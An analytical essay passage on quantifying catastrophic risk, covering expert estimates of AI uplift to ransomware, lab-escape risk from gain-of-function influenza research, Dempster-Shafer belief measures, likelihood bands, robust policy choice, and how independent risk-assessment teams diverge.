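Someone who compared only the estimates for the steps would have concluded that the people and the language model agreed. The model's estimates for the steps differed from the human average by no more than 6% on average, and never by more than 15%. Its estimates for quantities were up to 70% lower. If it had been 70% lower on attackers, attempts and damage together, its estimated loss would have been 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 of the human figure, or about 37 times lower. The actual gap in the estimated increase in total risk was more than tenfold at its largest.

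In the discussion, the experts gave reasons on both sides for each factor:

| Factor | Why AI might add a lot | Why AI might add little |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Newcomers could work alone, using old ransomware code that is freely available | Gangs control entry (one asked for a deposit of one bitcoin), and a threat from an unknown name is less credible |
| Attempts per attacker | The slowest parts of an attack are technical, and AI could speed them up | More attacks mean more risk of attracting attention |
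| Moving through the network | AI could automate hours of trial and error | Trial and error can set off alarms |
| Getting the victim to pay | AI could find more damaging data and write more persuasively | Payment depends on company policy, and victims may have help from professional negotiators |

Getting the victim to pay was one of the most disputed steps. The experts were unsure whether an AI system that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom. Some argued that these abilities used to improve together because they came from the same general training on text, but that newer training methods improve technical skills more than writing. Researchers could investigate this before any attack happens by testing how well systems with different hacking scores negotiate. SaferAI hopes to turn vague disputes about how dangerous AI is into narrower questions like this one, which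 an experiment could answer.

Some of the spread probably came from mistakes rather than disagreement. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, which they seem to have overlooked. Another gave the same answer for every task linked to a factor, however hard the task. Numbers make such slips easy to see, but anyone who looks only at the spread will mistake them for differences of opinion.

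Explicit numbers also exposed a fault in the risk models. For state espionage and for ransomware against large firms, the results implied that the best AI systems of October 2025 *reduced* the risk. This was partly because the language model used as an estimator predicted that clumsy AI tools would slow skilled attackers down. The rest was an unintended effect of how it set ranges. It often replaced a lopsided range with a narrow, even one, which can lower the average even when the middle value rises. For example, if the baseline damage could be 1, 2 or 30 with equal chances, the average is 11. Raising the middle value to 3 but changing the range to 1 to 5 lowers the average to 3. If the researchers had reported only "little or no uplift", nobody would have had a reason to look for the error.

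### Limits of the cyber models

Networks of this kind usually include a "leak", the probability that an attack succeeds by a route the model doesn't list. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. If the listed routes succeed 10% of the time and unlisted routes would independently succeed 5% of the time, the true probability of success is 14.5%. With the leak set to zero, an expert who thinks the model has missed something also has no input to change.

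The models also simplify how steps depend on each other. Experts estimate the chance of each step given success in the step before it. This is correct if the expert assumes that every earlier step has also succeeded, but an expert who considers only the previous step will give estimates that are too low. In the earlier example of five linked steps, where the true chance of success was 1 in 100, such an expert would estimate 10% for the first step and about 18% for each of the others, which gives an overall chance of roughly 1 in 9,000. The models also ignore that easier attacks probably attract more attackers.

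The rule for interpreting benchmark scores is another weak point. The best system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which the researchers had ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in difficulty. They added these ranks to get 113, found that the numbers from 1 to 14 sum to 105, and concluded that task 14 was the hardest the system could do. The model therefore treats a system that had solved task 41 and failed many easier ones as if it had solved only the 14 easiest. The researchers call the rule imperfect, and because they published it, a critic can try a different one.

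The claim that a failed prediction counts against the model is harder to defend. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues warn against treating the results as forecasts of real risk. The estimates assume that attackers make full use of an AI system's abilities and that defenders don't improve in response, so a year without extra losses might only mean the safeguards worked. Attack statistics and AI abilities also change at the same time, which makes it hard to link one to the other. The method paper notes this last problem and proposes registering predictions before experiments that measure uplift as a better test.

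Their cautions about extreme losses and about using the exact numbers to make decisions apply here too, though they think comparing risks may already be useful. So far, the study has given more support to the claim that numbers show where people disagree than to the claim about failed predictions.

### The dispute over laboratory-made influenza

An older argument about epidemics is a test with much higher stakes. Some virologists alter bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between mammals, to learn how a natural pandemic might begin. Critics fear that an infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) describes how 22 virologists announced plans to extend the work to a second type of bird flu when no international rules governed such projects.

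The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby used records of laboratory infections to estimate the risk that gain-of-function experiments would cause a pandemic. According to a summary by Daniel Rozell, quoted in the ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research*, they put the risk at 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that one high-security laboratory does the work. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who had carried out some of the experiments, started from the same data and concluded that his laboratory would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years.

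The two estimates differ by a factor of 3 million to 33 million. The table compares the possible sources of the gap. It includes the number of laboratories because the arms-control researcher Lynn Klotz looks at all of them together. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports 14 laboratories as of 2017.

| Factor | What each side used | Effect on the estimate |
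|---|---|---|
| Infection records | Lipsitch and Inglesby tried two sets, one counted per laboratory and one per worker; Fouchier began with the same data | Up to about 30-fold, if a laboratory has five full-time workers |
| Number of laboratories | Lipsitch and Inglesby's main figure and Fouchier's are for one; Klotz considers all 14 | 14-fold |
| Special precautions | Lipsitch and Inglesby used the record of high-security laboratories in general; Fouchier gave his own laboratory credit for extra measures | 3 million to 33 million-fold |

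Almost the whole gap between Fouchier's estimate and his critics' therefore comes from how much he assumed precautions reduce the risk. To reduce it that far, they would have to work as well as about seven independent barriers that each stop nine accidents in ten. If a single problem, such as a worker concealing an exposure, disabled all the barriers in even one of every 1,000 accidents, then however good the barriers were otherwise, the risk could not fall below one in 10 million a year. That is at least 3,000 times Fouchier's figure. The useful question is how often laboratory precautions fail together, and neither side could have answered it from a count of past infections.

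That count can't settle much else either. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* lists 639 reports of possible releases and 11 infections in the United States from 2004 to 2010. None of the infections spread to anyone else, but even if each had a 24% chance of spreading, there would be a 5% chance that none of the 11 did. None of them involved a virus that had been altered to spread between mammals, either.

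Klotz's factor is small by comparison, but it changes what the numbers mean for policy. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, fourteen laboratories would have a 1.4% to 13% chance of causing a pandemic over ten years. At Fouchier's rate, the chance would be about one in 240 million. Yet all the annual figures for a single laboratory are below 1%, so they would all count as "exceptionally unlikely" on the climate panel's scale.

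Readers can also check explicit figures. Lipsitch and Inglesby expected a pandemic to kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, and the summary gives the expected toll as 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. At the lower probability of 0.01%, the low end should be 200. It is ten times too high because both ends of the published range seem to use the higher probability.

The United States paused funding for some of this research in 2014 and commissioned a separate assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports the firm's estimate that all such American research has a 0.002% to 0.1% chance a year of causing an accidental pandemic. This is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates would imply for several laboratories, but even its low end is more than 600,000 times Fouchier's figure for his own laboratory. *Basic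 Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, by two of the firm's staff (Ritterson and Casagrande 2017), then called for basic research on laboratory safety. That is a sensible response, since the dispute is about how well precautions work. It also suggests that finding where people disagree can be much quicker than settling the disagreement.

### Stories and shared models

A critic could reply that a detailed story would have shown the disagreement just as well. Anyone who described a laboratory accident step by step would have discussed the precautions, and Fouchier would have said that his were excellent. The ransomware experts also made their most useful arguments in words.

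A small test by SaferAI gives some support to both sides. The researchers sent a cybersecurity expert a model with twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the written reasons, and warned him that some values might be false. He objected to all three. In one case, they had cut the chance that attackers could collect valuable files from 90% to 25% and written that security logs would expose the attackers. He replied that logs matter only if somebody reads them, an objection he could have made without seeing a number.

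In another case they had raised the chance that attackers could run their own programs on the victim's computers from 50% to 85%. He called this "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. If the scenario had said only that attackers "often" manage this step, it would have fit all three figures, and he would have had nothing to correct. Murray and colleagues conclude that their review process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks, but one forewarned reviewer is weak evidence for that.

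Explicit numbers can show which disagreement matters most, which a story can't do. Suppose two experts start from 200 ransomware groups and a 30% chance that a victim pays. One expects AI to raise these to 220 groups and 45%, while the other expects 1,000 groups and 33%. They might spend an hour arguing about payment, where their estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, and hardly mention the number of groups, where they differ by a factor of 4.5. The numbers don't explain either expert's reasons, so SaferAI was right to collect those along with the estimates. But this takes a lot of work, and nobody seems to have checked whether experts could find most of the same disputes by spending a few hours on a good story.

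The more serious objection is that a shared model can hide disagreement about the model itself. An expert given a form with ten factors will usually fill in all ten, even if they think the real danger lies elsewhere. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that breaking an attack into small steps makes each one easier to estimate but leaves out possibilities that an expert would have allowed for in an overall judgement. Experts may also picture different methods for the same step, so the combined estimates may not describe any attack that could actually happen.

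In the ransomware study, moving through the network could mean exploiting a software flaw or tricking an employee, so two experts who both answer 60% may be thinking of different things, just as the members of Kent's board were. Budescu and colleagues make a similar point about the climate panel, which called a "large abrupt transition" in ocean currents very unlikely without saying how large or how abrupt. Replacing "very unlikely" with a percentage would not have clarified which event the panel meant.

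Organisers can bring such disagreements into the open by asking each expert for an overall estimate before showing anyone the model, then comparing it with the result that the expert's own inputs produce. If an expert says 5% overall but the inputs give 0.5%, either the expert has made a mistake or the model leaves out something the expert has in mind. Organisers can also ask each expert to estimate the leak instead of setting it to zero. Murray and colleagues suggest a more thorough approach, having several experts build their own models before trying to agree on one, but they note that this would cost more.

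Some disagreements don't belong in a risk model. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) draw on the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of research ethics, to argue that experiments that put lives at risk are acceptable only if the benefits are large enough and can't be obtained more safely. A virologist could accept every number in their risk estimate and still think that no safer experiment would answer the question.

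## The case for numbers other than a single probability

A third group in this debate distrusts figures like 0.15% a year but still wants numbers. They think people can measure their ignorance, but that a single probability is a bad way to do it because it mixes what the evidence supports with what the analyst assumed about the rest. Engineers have made the same complaint about their own models. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, imagine a system that failed because of one of three components. An expert gives component A a 0.3 chance of being the cause and knows nothing about B and C. If an analyst splits the remaining 0.7 evenly, B and C get 0.35 each, which makes each of them more likely than A to be the cause, even though the expert knows nothing about either. Dempster-Shafer theory lets the analyst assign 0.7 to "B or C" without dividing it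 between them.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026) applies that theory to AI catastrophes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in May 2026. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) The brief begins with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and you don't know what is on the other three.

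| Measure | What it expresses | Reasoning | Answer for a star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | How strongly the evidence supports a star | One side certainly has one | 1/6 |
| Plausibility | How far the evidence fails to rule a star out | Only two sides certainly don't | 4/6 |
| Probability | How likely a star is | One in three of the sides you have seen | 1/3 |

The gap between belief and plausibility, 3/6, represents what you don't know. If you had seen all six sides, the three measures would be equal. The probability of 1/3 depends on assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Someone who gave each hidden side an even chance of a star would get 5/12, or 42%. You can calculate belief and plausibility without assuming anything about the hidden sides, which is their main attraction.

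Unlike probabilities, degrees of belief in a claim and in its opposite don't have to add up to 100%. Lohn imagines a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The accusation justifies 80% belief in his guilt but no belief in his innocence, because if the witness is unreliable, the accusation isn't evidence either way.

Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I]: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. The three add up to one. Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as C ÷ (C + N). The die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Two very different triplets can yield the same probability:

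| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

An expert with the top triplet claims to know everything relevant, and most of it counts against a catastrophe. A policymaker who trusts that expert has to decide whether to accept a one in four chance, and more research won't help. An expert with the bottom triplet has almost no evidence in either direction, so the policymaker might reasonably want to find out more first. Lohn adds that a person who says "25%" may really mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], which says that they are a quarter of the way to being convinced and see no evidence against a catastrophe. Sceptical and concerned forecasters whose probabilities differ 250-fold could even, mathematically, have the same belief in catastrophe and differ only over the case against it.

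Much of the problem in this example comes from the conversion formula, so the example is less damaging to probability than it looks. The bottom triplet's 25% rests on 0.4% of the possible evidence. If N fell from 0.003 to 0.001, the probability would jump to 50%. An expert with [0.01, 0, 0.99], who has a tiny amount of evidence for a catastrophe and none against, would get a probability of 100%. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give the bottom triplet a probability of 49.9% instead of 25%. An ordinary probability with a range around it could also distinguish the two experts, as it can distinguish a tested coin from a bent one. Lohn objects that such ranges usually come with a particular curve, such as a bell curve, that nobody can justify.

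A further difficulty is that nobody knows the total amount of information needed to assess AI risk, whereas a die has six sides to count. Lohn suggests asking experts what fraction of the necessary information they have, but it is hard to see how anyone could answer 0.004 rather than 0.1. Lohn accepts that these measures are also attempts "to quantify the unknowable", and that they might prove less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. The practical recommendation is that policymakers keep asking for a probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against. Those two added questions seem worth asking even if nobody puts numbers on the answers.

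### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A is 15% confident of a catastrophe and expert B is 20% confident, and each is certain about the rest. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. To combine them, Lohn multiplies every pair of entries:

| | B: catastrophe (0.2) | B: no catastrophe (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| **A: catastrophe (0.15)** | 0.03 (agreement) | 0.12 (conflict) |
| **A: no catastrophe (0.85)** | 0.17 (conflict) | 0.68 (agreement) |

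The total conflict is 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so the combined belief is 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.042. Under Yager's rule, the analyst counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], or a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32.

If the experts' remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their answers don't conflict, and the combined belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.8) = 0.32, with a plausibility of 1. The same two answers, "15%" and "20%", therefore combine to a belief of 4% or 32% depending on what the experts meant by the rest, which is probably Lohn's best argument for asking them.

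The 4% is still strange because it is far below either expert's estimate. Lohn notes that Dempster's rule here gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities. But the calculation starts from even odds, so it counts any estimate below 50% as evidence against a catastrophe. If everyone had started at 1%, a move to 15% or 20% would reflect strong evidence for one, and the two estimates, if independent, would combine to about 81%. The effect is extreme for rare events. If Righetti's baseline of 0.15% and his reviewers' 0.1% were treated as independent, with no weight assigned to ignorance, they would combine to about 1 in 665,000.

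Lohn restricts both rules to independent evidence. For experts who have read the same papers, as most AI experts have, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of geometric average. Pooling estimates of 0.15% and 0.1% this way gives about 0.12%. An analyst who chose the wrong method would be off by a factor of about 800, so the choice of method matters far more than the difference between the experts' estimates.

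### Zadeh's two doctors

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that Dempster's rule can give very bad results when sources strongly disagree. In his example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and puts the chance of a brain tumour at 1%. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also puts the chance of a tumour at 1%. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) works through the arithmetic. The conflict is 0.9999, and the doctors overlap only on the tumour, at 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dividing that by 1 − 0.9999 gives 1, so the combined diagnosis is that the patient certainly has a tumour, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

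Defenders of the rule don't accept that this refutes it. *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (2013) says in a footnote that Glenn Shafer, who developed the theory, replied convincingly in 1984. One possible defence is that the mistake is to trust both doctors completely. Each doctor gave the other's diagnosis no chance at all, so if both are perfectly reliable, a tumour is the only possibility left. Multiplying ordinary probabilities would give the same answer.

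Analysts can correct this mistake by discounting each source for unreliability before combining them, as *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) describes. If each doctor is 90% reliable, Dempster's rule gives 47% belief to meningitis, 47% to concussion, 1% to a tumour and 5% to ignorance. Without discounting, Yager's rule assigns 99.99% to ignorance. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares several rules on a milder version, in which the doctors are 90% sure. Dubois and Prade's rule puts 81% on the diagnosis being one of the two the doctors favour, which is close to what most people would conclude. But analysts can then choose among several answers, which Lohn calls an important shortcoming.

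*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* reports the common advice to check the level of conflict before trusting a result. That check would catch Zadeh's case, but the conflict figure is a poor measure of disagreement. Two experts who both give [0.5, 0.5, 0] agree exactly, yet their conflict is 0.5, higher than the 0.29 for Lohn's pair. Comparing experts' original answers is a better way to find where they disagree.

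### Factor-of-ten bands

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) keep probability but state it coarsely. Assessors place each scenario in one of nine likelihood bands, nearly all a factor of ten wide, and one of six levels of severity. A table then converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. Wisakanto and colleagues intend the bands to limit the false precision of exact figures for unprecedented events, and they point out that people find it hard to tell one very small probability from another.

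Bands would have stopped Righetti from writing "146 deaths", but a small change in an estimate near a boundary can move it into a different band. The table below uses the bands' scale for an event that kills between 40,000 and 3.5 million people.

| Annual probability | Likelihood band | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 5 |
| 0.15% | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 6 |
| 0.9% | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 6 |
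| 1.1% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 7 |

If AI raised the risk sixfold, from 0.15% to 0.9%, the risk level would stay the same. A further rise to 1.1%, which no evidence about bioterrorism could detect, would increase the level. Experts' estimates will often fall on the edges between levels, because the edges are round numbers and people like to answer in them. Righetti's estimate with AI help (1.0%) and his reviewers' baseline (0.1%) both fall exactly on an edge.

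The scale also has no band for probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. An assessor who thinks the chance of a global catastrophe is one in a billion therefore has to choose between a risk level of 6, from the band just above the gap, and 0, from the band below it.

A single band can include very different risks. Level 6 in the table covers anything from 40 expected deaths a year (1 in 1,000 times 40,000) to 35,000 (1 in 100 times 3.5 million). A band can also be too narrow. Righetti's range for the baseline spans a factor of seventy, so putting his estimate in a single band would make it look more precise than he claimed. Multiplying the probabilities of several steps widens the range further. If three steps each have a probability between 1 in 10 and 1, their combined probability could be anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1, which covers three bands.

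Wisakanto and colleagues defend the fixed width as a simple substitute for working out the uncertainty of every estimate, and they allow assessors to enter several bands for one scenario. Their method is deliberately cautious. After a team discusses its differences, it records the highest remaining estimate, and the summary gives the highest risk level in each group of scenarios. A larger team or a longer list of scenarios will therefore tend to produce a higher level even if the risk is the same, so readers shouldn't take the result as a best guess.

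Bands seem most useful for sorting a long list of risks that nobody has studied closely. Once an analyst has a number and a range, converting them to a band discards information and moves the false precision to the boundaries between bands. The method of Murray and colleagues, for example, already produces a number and a range, and each expert chooses the range's width.

### Intervals and ratings of knowledge

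Another option is to give a lower and an upper probability without choosing a value between them. Peter Walley, a statistician who developed the theory of imprecise probability, explained such intervals through bets. Your lower probability reflects the most you would pay for a ticket that pays out if the event happens, and your upper probability reflects the least you would accept for selling one. If your interval for an epidemic is 0.02% to 1.4%, you would pay up to $200 for a ticket that pays $1 million if an epidemic occurs, and you would sell one for $14,000 or more. Between those prices you would neither buy nor sell, whereas a conventional Bayesian has a single price for both.

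Walley's interval differs from the credible intervals earlier in the debate, even when the end points are the same. Righetti's range comes with a probability distribution, so it has an average (roughly 0.35%), but no average can be calculated from Walley's interval because it has no distribution. *The Logical Foundations Of Evidential Reasoning* shows that belief and plausibility correspond to lower and upper probabilities of this kind, although Lohn warns that the correspondence can fail after an analyst combines conflicting sources.

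Intervals widen quickly when the probabilities of several steps are multiplied. If an attack needs five steps and each has a 5% to 20% chance of success, the overall chance is between about 1 in 3 million and 1 in 3,000, a factor of roughly a thousand. Monte Carlo simulation would usually give a narrower range, because independent errors partly cancel out. But if one expert was too optimistic about every step, the errors are not independent, and the wider interval better reflects the uncertainty.

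Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, has argued that "probability has to be removed from the definition of risk" (quoted by Lohn). In practice, though, he proposes that the analyst still state a probability but add a rating of the knowledge behind it. That knowledge is weak if, for example, the assumptions are great simplifications, reliable data are scarce, experts disagree or nobody understands the process well. Righetti does something similar by rating his evidence as poor for three of his six inputs. This suggests rating the whole estimate as weak, since errors in any input carry through to the product.

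Readers can tell from the rating that a figure may change a lot, which they can't tell from 0.15% alone. But "weak" is as open to different interpretations as the phrases that misled Sherman Kent's colleagues, so the rating is most useful with a range.

### Choosing without a single probability

People who distrust all these figures can look for a policy that does tolerably well whichever estimate is right. Suppose an epidemic would cost $10 trillion. A government can do nothing, spend $1 billion a year on screening DNA orders, which halves the risk, or impose a ban that costs $50 billion a year and removes 90% of it. The costs and effects are invented, but the three probabilities are Righetti's baseline and the ends of its range. Each entry is the total expected cost a year, in billions of dollars:

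| Policy | Risk 0.02% | Risk 0.15% | Risk 1.4% | Most it could lose against the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 15 | 140 | 76 |
| Screening | 2 | 8.5 | 71 | 7 |
| Ban | 50.2 | 51.5 | 64 | 48.2 |

Screening is the robust choice because it is best or tied for best in two of the columns and only $7 billion worse than the ban in the other. A government could adopt it without deciding which estimate to believe.

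But the result depends on which estimates are in the table. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and still help if the risk is negligible. A commenter on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, replied that policies should also help if the risk is high. If we add a column for a risk of 13%, the top of Righetti's range with AI help, screening could cost $471 billion more than the ban, while the ban's worst shortfall stays at $48.2 billion. The ban then becomes the robust choice, even though nobody has said how likely the 13% estimate is.

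Bayesians object more generally that a decision implies odds whether or not anyone states them. With the costs above, screening beats doing nothing only if the annual risk is more than 0.02%, and the ban beats screening only if it is more than about 1.2%. A government that wants the lowest expected cost and chooses screening is acting as if the risk lies between those figures. If it declines to give a probability, critics can't examine the judgement behind its choice.

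This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that refusing to quantify is neutral. But the government's choice implies only a wide range of odds, so the argument doesn't show that the government needs a single number. The implied odds may also be wrong. As the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out, the theory of subjective probability requires only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with each other, so two governments could choose opposite policies and both meet that requirement.

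In a comment on AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral researcher proposes starting with the thresholds at which a decision would change. In the researcher's example, the government would ask experts whether the risk is above 1.2%, which is easier to judge than an exact figure. The same approach could improve probability bands by putting an edge at 1.2%, where the policy would change, instead of at a round number such as 1%.

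A wide interval that includes the threshold leaves open what a government should do. Lohn expects that high ignorance could produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that lead to more aggressive action, and Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a lack of precise data is a reason for more precaution when the stakes are catastrophic. Plausibility alone can't justify more precaution, because it is high for almost anything nobody has studied. In the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the plausibility of a catastrophe is 0.997, but the plausibility of *no* catastrophe is 0.999. The argument for caution has to rest on the stakes and on whether the precaution is cheap or easy to reverse.

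A wide interval is a better argument for research. In the original table, a government that has chosen screening would save $7 billion a year by switching to the ban if it learned that the risk was 1.4%. A $100 million study that could reveal this within a year would pay for itself over the following year if the chance of that finding were above about 1.4%. The decision to investigate therefore also requires a probability, though a rough estimate is enough.

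## Whether separate teams reach the same number

An estimate may depend on who makes it. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with identical information must reach the same figure. To see how closely practice matches this, organisers can give several competent teams the same system and documents, keep them apart, and compare their answers. If the answers differ widely, each number reflects the team as well as the system.

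Agreement would not prove the teams right, since they might share a mistake, but disagreement shows that at least one team is wrong. If two estimates of the same frequency differ by a factor of 1,000, at least one of them is off by a factor of about 32 (the square root of 1,000) or more, whatever the true frequency is.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

The ASSURANCE project ran this test on a chemical plant between 1998 and 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams from six European countries analysed the same ammonia store. The store had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. The teams visited the site once and received the same documents, and the organisers shared the answers to each team's questions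 with all the teams.

Each team analysed the plant with its own methods and also assessed eleven accidents from a common list. Six teams estimated frequencies, and the seventh counted how many independent things would have to go wrong for each accident to happen. The table gives six of the eleven accidents. The last column shows the results after the organisers asked the teams to recalculate with the same basic facts about the plant.

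| Accident | Lowest and highest estimates per year | Gap | Gap with shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 1 in 50 million to 1 in 2,500 | 20,000-fold | 6-fold |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 1 in 29 million to 1 in 4,300 | 6,800-fold | 44-fold |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 1 in 7 million to 1 in 270 | 25,000-fold | 14,000-fold |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 1 in 240,000 to 1 in 170 | 1,400-fold | 615-fold |
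| Pressurised tank bursts | 1 in 2 million to 1 in 77,000 | 26-fold | 33-fold |
| Truck's tank bursts | 1 in 670 million to 1 in 4 million | 150-fold | 3,100-fold |

Some of the disagreement was about facts that the teams could have checked by calling the plant. One team assumed that the 10-inch pipe was in use for 8,000 hours a year, and another assumed 20. The teams also analysed different lengths of pipe, from 10 metres to about 900. Once the organisers fixed these facts, the gap nearly disappeared.

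Other causes of disagreement were harder to remove. The teams took failure rates from different databases, or different rates from the same database, and counted different causes of failure. Lauridsen and colleagues write that the recalculated estimates mostly agreed to within one or two orders of magnitude, except for the truck's unloading arm. This slightly overstates the agreement, because three other accidents still had gaps of more than 100-fold. Across all eleven accidents, the median gap fell from about 150-fold to 44-fold.

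The gap for the truck's unloading arm came mainly from one team, which considered four ways for the connection to fail: the arm could break, the truck could move, a flange could be defective, or someone could connect the flanges badly. Data existed only for the first, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses dominated its result. Without that team, the gap would have been 40-fold. Lauridsen and colleagues call its figure exceptionally pessimistic, but the exercise provided no way to show that it was wrong. The team may simply have listed routes to an accident that the others left out.

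Exact agreement wasn't always reassuring either. Two teams gave identical frequencies for the ship's unloading arm because both had multiplied the same failure rate by the same eight deliveries a year, so their results count as one piece of evidence, not two.

The six teams agreed much more closely on ranking. All six ranked a burst truck tank as the least likely accident, and four ranked the ship's unloading arm as the most likely. However, when the teams recalculated, one raised its estimate for the truck's tank more than 600-fold, which moved that accident from last place to fourth. The team that didn't use frequencies, which had counted safeguards without considering how good they were, had almost the reverse order from the start. It ranked the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship's arm among the least likely.

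The teams also disagreed about what an accident would do. For the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some assumed that the tank vanished and released everything at once, others that the outer concrete wall held the liquid, and one that 40% of the roof broke. For a burst pressurised tank, their estimates of the distance at which the gas would kill 1% of people ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres, even though this calculation involves no accident frequencies. If a planner kept houses outside that distance, where they could be built would depend on which team had the contract.

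Yet on one decision the spread made no difference. At a frequency of one in 100,000 a year, the teams' estimates of how many people an accident would affect ran from 20 to 2,000. The Dutch limit at that frequency is 10, so every team would have judged the plant unacceptable. (The organisers had invented a dense population near the plant to bring out differences, so this says nothing about the real site.)

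### An animal-disease laboratory in Kansas

Two risk assessments of one planned laboratory produced a similar gap. The US Department of Homeland Security wanted to build the laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, to study foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads fast among livestock. Congress required a risk assessment and withheld construction money until independent experts had reviewed it. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) compares the two resulting versions.

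The 2010 version implied a 70% chance that the virus would escape and start an outbreak during the laboratory's 50-year life. That figure came from just two routes, contaminated objects and workers without respiratory protection. In the 2012 version, the department considered 142 possible events, including earthquakes and tornadoes, and put the chance of any release over 50 years at 0.11%. The annual risk fell roughly 1,100-fold, from about 1 in 42 to 1 in 46,000.

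The gap is even larger when only day-to-day operations are compared. In the 2012 version, natural disasters were about 20 times as likely as operations to release the virus, so the risk of a release from operations was roughly one in a million a year. The 2010 figure for outbreaks through two operational routes was more than 20,000 times higher. It should have been lower, because an outbreak requires more than a release.

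Part of the change may be real, because architects had developed the design since the first assessment. But reviewers had criticised that assessment for possibly underestimating the risk, and the department's revision lowered the estimate further. The second review committee thought the new figure was too low. It objected that the analysts had treated all events as independent and had assumed, with little justification, that staff would make several times fewer errors than similar workers elsewhere. It also warned that small biases multiply. Three inputs that are each ten times too low would make the result 1,000 times too low, which is about the size of the annual gap.

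The National Research Council committee found that incomplete treatment of uncertainty gave a "false sense of precision". It said the analysts identified only uncertainty from random variation, so their ranges left out the lack of knowledge that probably mattered most.

The ranking of dangers changed too, with human error first in 2010 and earthquakes first in 2012. The committee agreed with the earlier ranking. It thought the 2012 analysts had used the wrong kind of ground shaking for a low building, which inflated the earthquake hazard perhaps 20-fold, and had ignored how strong the building would be. So the chemical-plant teams' agreement on ranking may not carry over to other subjects, because an analyst who underestimates human error and overestimates earthquakes will get the order wrong as well as the total.

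### Two earthquake studies

In the 1980s, the US Geological Survey warned that an earthquake like the one that struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 could happen elsewhere along the east coast. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, each estimated the yearly chance of strong shaking at reactor sites east of the Rocky Mountains. In a 1997 review, the National Research Council reported that the two studies ranked the sites in about the same order, but that Livermore's average estimates for a given site were consistently higher, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

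Livermore's first investigation found that the groups had used different models of ground motion and different cut-offs for small earthquakes, and that only Livermore had corrected for local soil and rock. This explained how the answers differed, but not why competent scientists with much the same data had chosen such different inputs. Further work at Livermore traced the problem to how the organisers had obtained experts' judgements. Allowing for this reduced the gap between the answers to small factors.

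One expert can greatly change an average. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is still 1 in 100,000, but the average is about 1 in 4,800, or about 21 times the median. Something like this seems to have happened at Livermore. *Seismic Working Group Meeting Of March 11 1991* describes ranges dominated by one expert's model, which used data from the western United States to predict shaking in the east. Reviewers questioned how well it matched eastern records.

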